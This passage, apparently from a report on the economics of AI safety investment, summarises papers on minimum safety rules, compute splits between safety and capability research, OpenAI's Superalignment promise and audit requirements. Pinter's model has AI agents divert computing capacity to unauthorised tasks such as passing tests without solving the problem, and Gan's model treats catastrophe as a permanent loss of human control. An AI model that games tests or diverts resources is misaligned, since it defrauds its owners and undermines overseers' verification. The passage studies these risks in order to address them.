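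Tsoy examines minimum safety rules for finished products and for the provider. A rule for finished products has no effect if its minimum is below the level that businesses would choose anyway. In the case above, a minimum equivalent to 1,100 examples would make each business buy more, and its product would become safer. A rule for the provider can have a weaker effect. Requiring the provider to buy 10,000 examples would save the industry money, but the businesses would buy fewer and their products would be no safer. A rule for the provider alone would make products safer only if it required more than a million examples.

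A strict rule of either kind could reduce profits so much that businesses stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. He also cites a model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business, in which weak regulation makes AI less safe. Tsoy attributes that result to the model's different assumptions about safety costs and its lack of competition and bargaining over fees. Both results are theoretical, so they don't establish how a real rule would work. Tsoy's result also applies only to ordinary accidents, not catastrophes.

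### Do owners check their AI agents enough?

In the working paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies harm that spreads between firms, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's income. No firm accounts for how its own agent adds to that risk.

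Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. Pinter finds that they don't necessarily buy too little of it, even though other firms share the benefit of a lower common risk, because verification also affects wages. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which makes employees more productive. The firms then compete for the same workers, which raises wages. Useful work becomes less profitable than each owner expected, so the agents also divert somewhat more.

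In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents divert 11.4% of capacity, and there is a 5.5% chance of losing a fifth of all income. The table shows how these results change when verification halves the agents' reward for cheating. The calculation leaves out the cost of verification and holds total AI capacity fixed.

| | Nobody verifies | One firm verifies | Every firm verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
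| Capacity diverted at a verifying firm | – | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Increase in its profit before any common loss | – | 12% | 4% |
| Chance of a common loss | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.7% |

A firm that verifies alone gains extra profit worth about 4.2% of its output. If every firm verifies, total output rises by only 3.8%, so owners would have slightly too much incentive to verify if common losses didn't matter. Including the lower chance of a common loss raises the total gain to about 4.8%, so owners have slightly too little incentive. If the common risk were smaller, they could again have too much.

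Pinter reaches a firmer conclusion about moving money from AI capacity to verification. If all firms made a small shift of this kind, starting from the choice that is best for their owners, useful output would stay about the same while diversion and the common risk fell. People would therefore be better off, even where adding verification without cutting capacity would not help. This result is for a one-sector economy. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other.

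These results depend on agents caring about their firm's profit as well as their test scores. An agent that cared only about its score wouldn't respond to wages or prices. Pinter also assumes that a common loss reduces firms' income but not agents' scores, and that the number of workers is fixed.

Nobody has measured the model's main inputs. Pinter asked four language models for estimates, and their 12 central answers imply that agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. The language models also supplied 36 further scenarios, two of which imply yearly chances of about 68% and 83%. These guesses are weak evidence about real firms.

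### Taking computing from customers or from research

To do more safety research, developers need to take computing from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a working paper (Gan, 2026), compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful. The paper's model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", during which AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. In the baseline, 50% of computing goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

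In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the computing customers receive. If they provide all the extra safety computing at a constant rate, their share becomes

45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

The remaining 9.8 percentage points raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%. This speeds up safety learning by only about 36%, because half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns.

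| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Assumed chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant extra safety research, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Early extra safety research, taken from customers | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Early safety research reduces risk more than later research because it protects against all the dangers that follow. Customers also lose less by giving up computing early, when there is less of it and the models are weaker.

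The risk figures are assumptions or follow from assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk to 40%. If the risk without extra safety research is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the plan cuts the model's underlying hazard by about half.

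Whether customers or capability research should supply the computing depends partly on how much computing customers could use after the takeoff period. Slowing research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that research will free up after takeoff. In the baseline, taking computing from customers reduces risk with less loss if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing afterwards. Below that threshold, capability research should contribute too. It should also contribute if the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of their services, even if customers could use all the freed computing, because each further cut hurts them more.

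The answer also changes if capability research already takes up more than 64% of computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety research there should come from slowing capability research. But that 73% includes free access to Claude. Without it, the share could be as low as the 66% estimated earlier, and some of that went to safety research and the company's internal use, so capability research's share may be above or below 64%.

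The assumption about how the value of customer services grows with computing matters even more. If the value grows with the fourth root of computing instead of the square root, the 63.5% threshold rises to 240%, so capability research should contribute whatever customers can use. If the value grows in direct proportion, the threshold falls to 36.5%.

Gan's model has a regulator choose the split, so it doesn't predict what a developer would do. Demand for Anthropic's computing exceeds supply, and Gan infers that if Anthropic leaves some of that demand unmet to protect its research, it must value the research above the lost sales. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic more than society.

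### Promises and minimum shares

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for research on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

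The promise was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year with most of the computing in the fourth year. On the last reading, even the New Yorker's figure would have been enough for the first three years. Because the promise covered only computing secured by July 2023, the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If OpenAI had provided 5% of that original amount each year while its total computing doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

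Other proposals would apply to the whole industry. Gan notes that in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The table applies several shares to Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, using the earlier estimate of $5.93 billion for research and internal use.

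| Share for safety | Amount |
|---|---|
| 6% of research computing, Anthropic's own estimate for one week in 2026 | $0.36 billion |
| 14.8% of all computing, as in Gan's constant plan | $1.32 billion |
| 20% of all computing, one reading of OpenAI's promise | $1.79 billion |
| A third of research computing, based on Bengio and colleagues' proposal | $1.98 billion |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic's 6% relies on staff labelling the work as best they could, and the proposal by Bengio and colleagues also covers salaries and ethical use.

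Critics of a minimum share can object that safety work has no clear boundary. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet the minimum by relabelling work it already planned to do. Anthropic doesn't assess its shared pool of computing by individual workload, so an auditor would need accounts that the company doesn't yet keep.

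Gan offers a partial reply. He tested fixed rules under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. When safety work didn't also advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe under a rule chosen in advance was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best comparable rule chosen with full knowledge. When safety work did advance capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points in the main case, because safety work delayed progress less than the regulator had expected and the regulator could have required more of it. On this account, overlap between the two kinds of research is a reason to set a higher minimum. But Gan assumes that the regulator can see how much computing goes to safety work, so his reply doesn't deal with false labels.

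A minimum share also rewards spending regardless of what it achieves. An expensive test that changed no decision would count for more towards the minimum than the "Deep Ignorance" filter, which added less than 1% to the computation used in training. For common errors, a regulator could instead limit the failure rate and let developers find the cheapest way to meet that limit. This is impractical for failures too rare to appear in testing, so the case for a minimum share is stronger there.

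### What rules about testing and audits do to the budget

Rules can also require particular kinds of work without setting a total. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run and document adversarial tests. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring their models' abilities and alignment. Under the accord, each company's own staff check that its internal controls are effective, an outside auditor reviews those controls, and a committee of the board supervises what comes of both. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't reserve any computing for safety research.

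Requirements like these favour safety testing and documentation over data curation. Whether that reduces harm depends on what the developer gives up to meet them. In the earlier threat-modelling example, a developer with $1 million bought fact-checking and misuse safeguards for $500,000 each. If a new law required $500,000 of audits and the budget stayed the same, the developer would drop the misuse safeguards, which avoided $1.5 million of expected losses. The audits would then reduce total harm only if they avoided more than $1.5 million of expected losses. If the developer increased its budget instead, the audits would be worthwhile if they avoided more than the $500,000 they cost.

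The same requirement can also be much harder on a small developer. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's operating expenses at the rate of the first nine months of 2026, but about 1.2% of MiniMax's expenses at its 2025 rate. A regulator could exempt smaller companies or, as Tsoy suggests for safety investment generally, pay part of the cost. An exemption would leave some capable models untested, and a subsidy would need public money.
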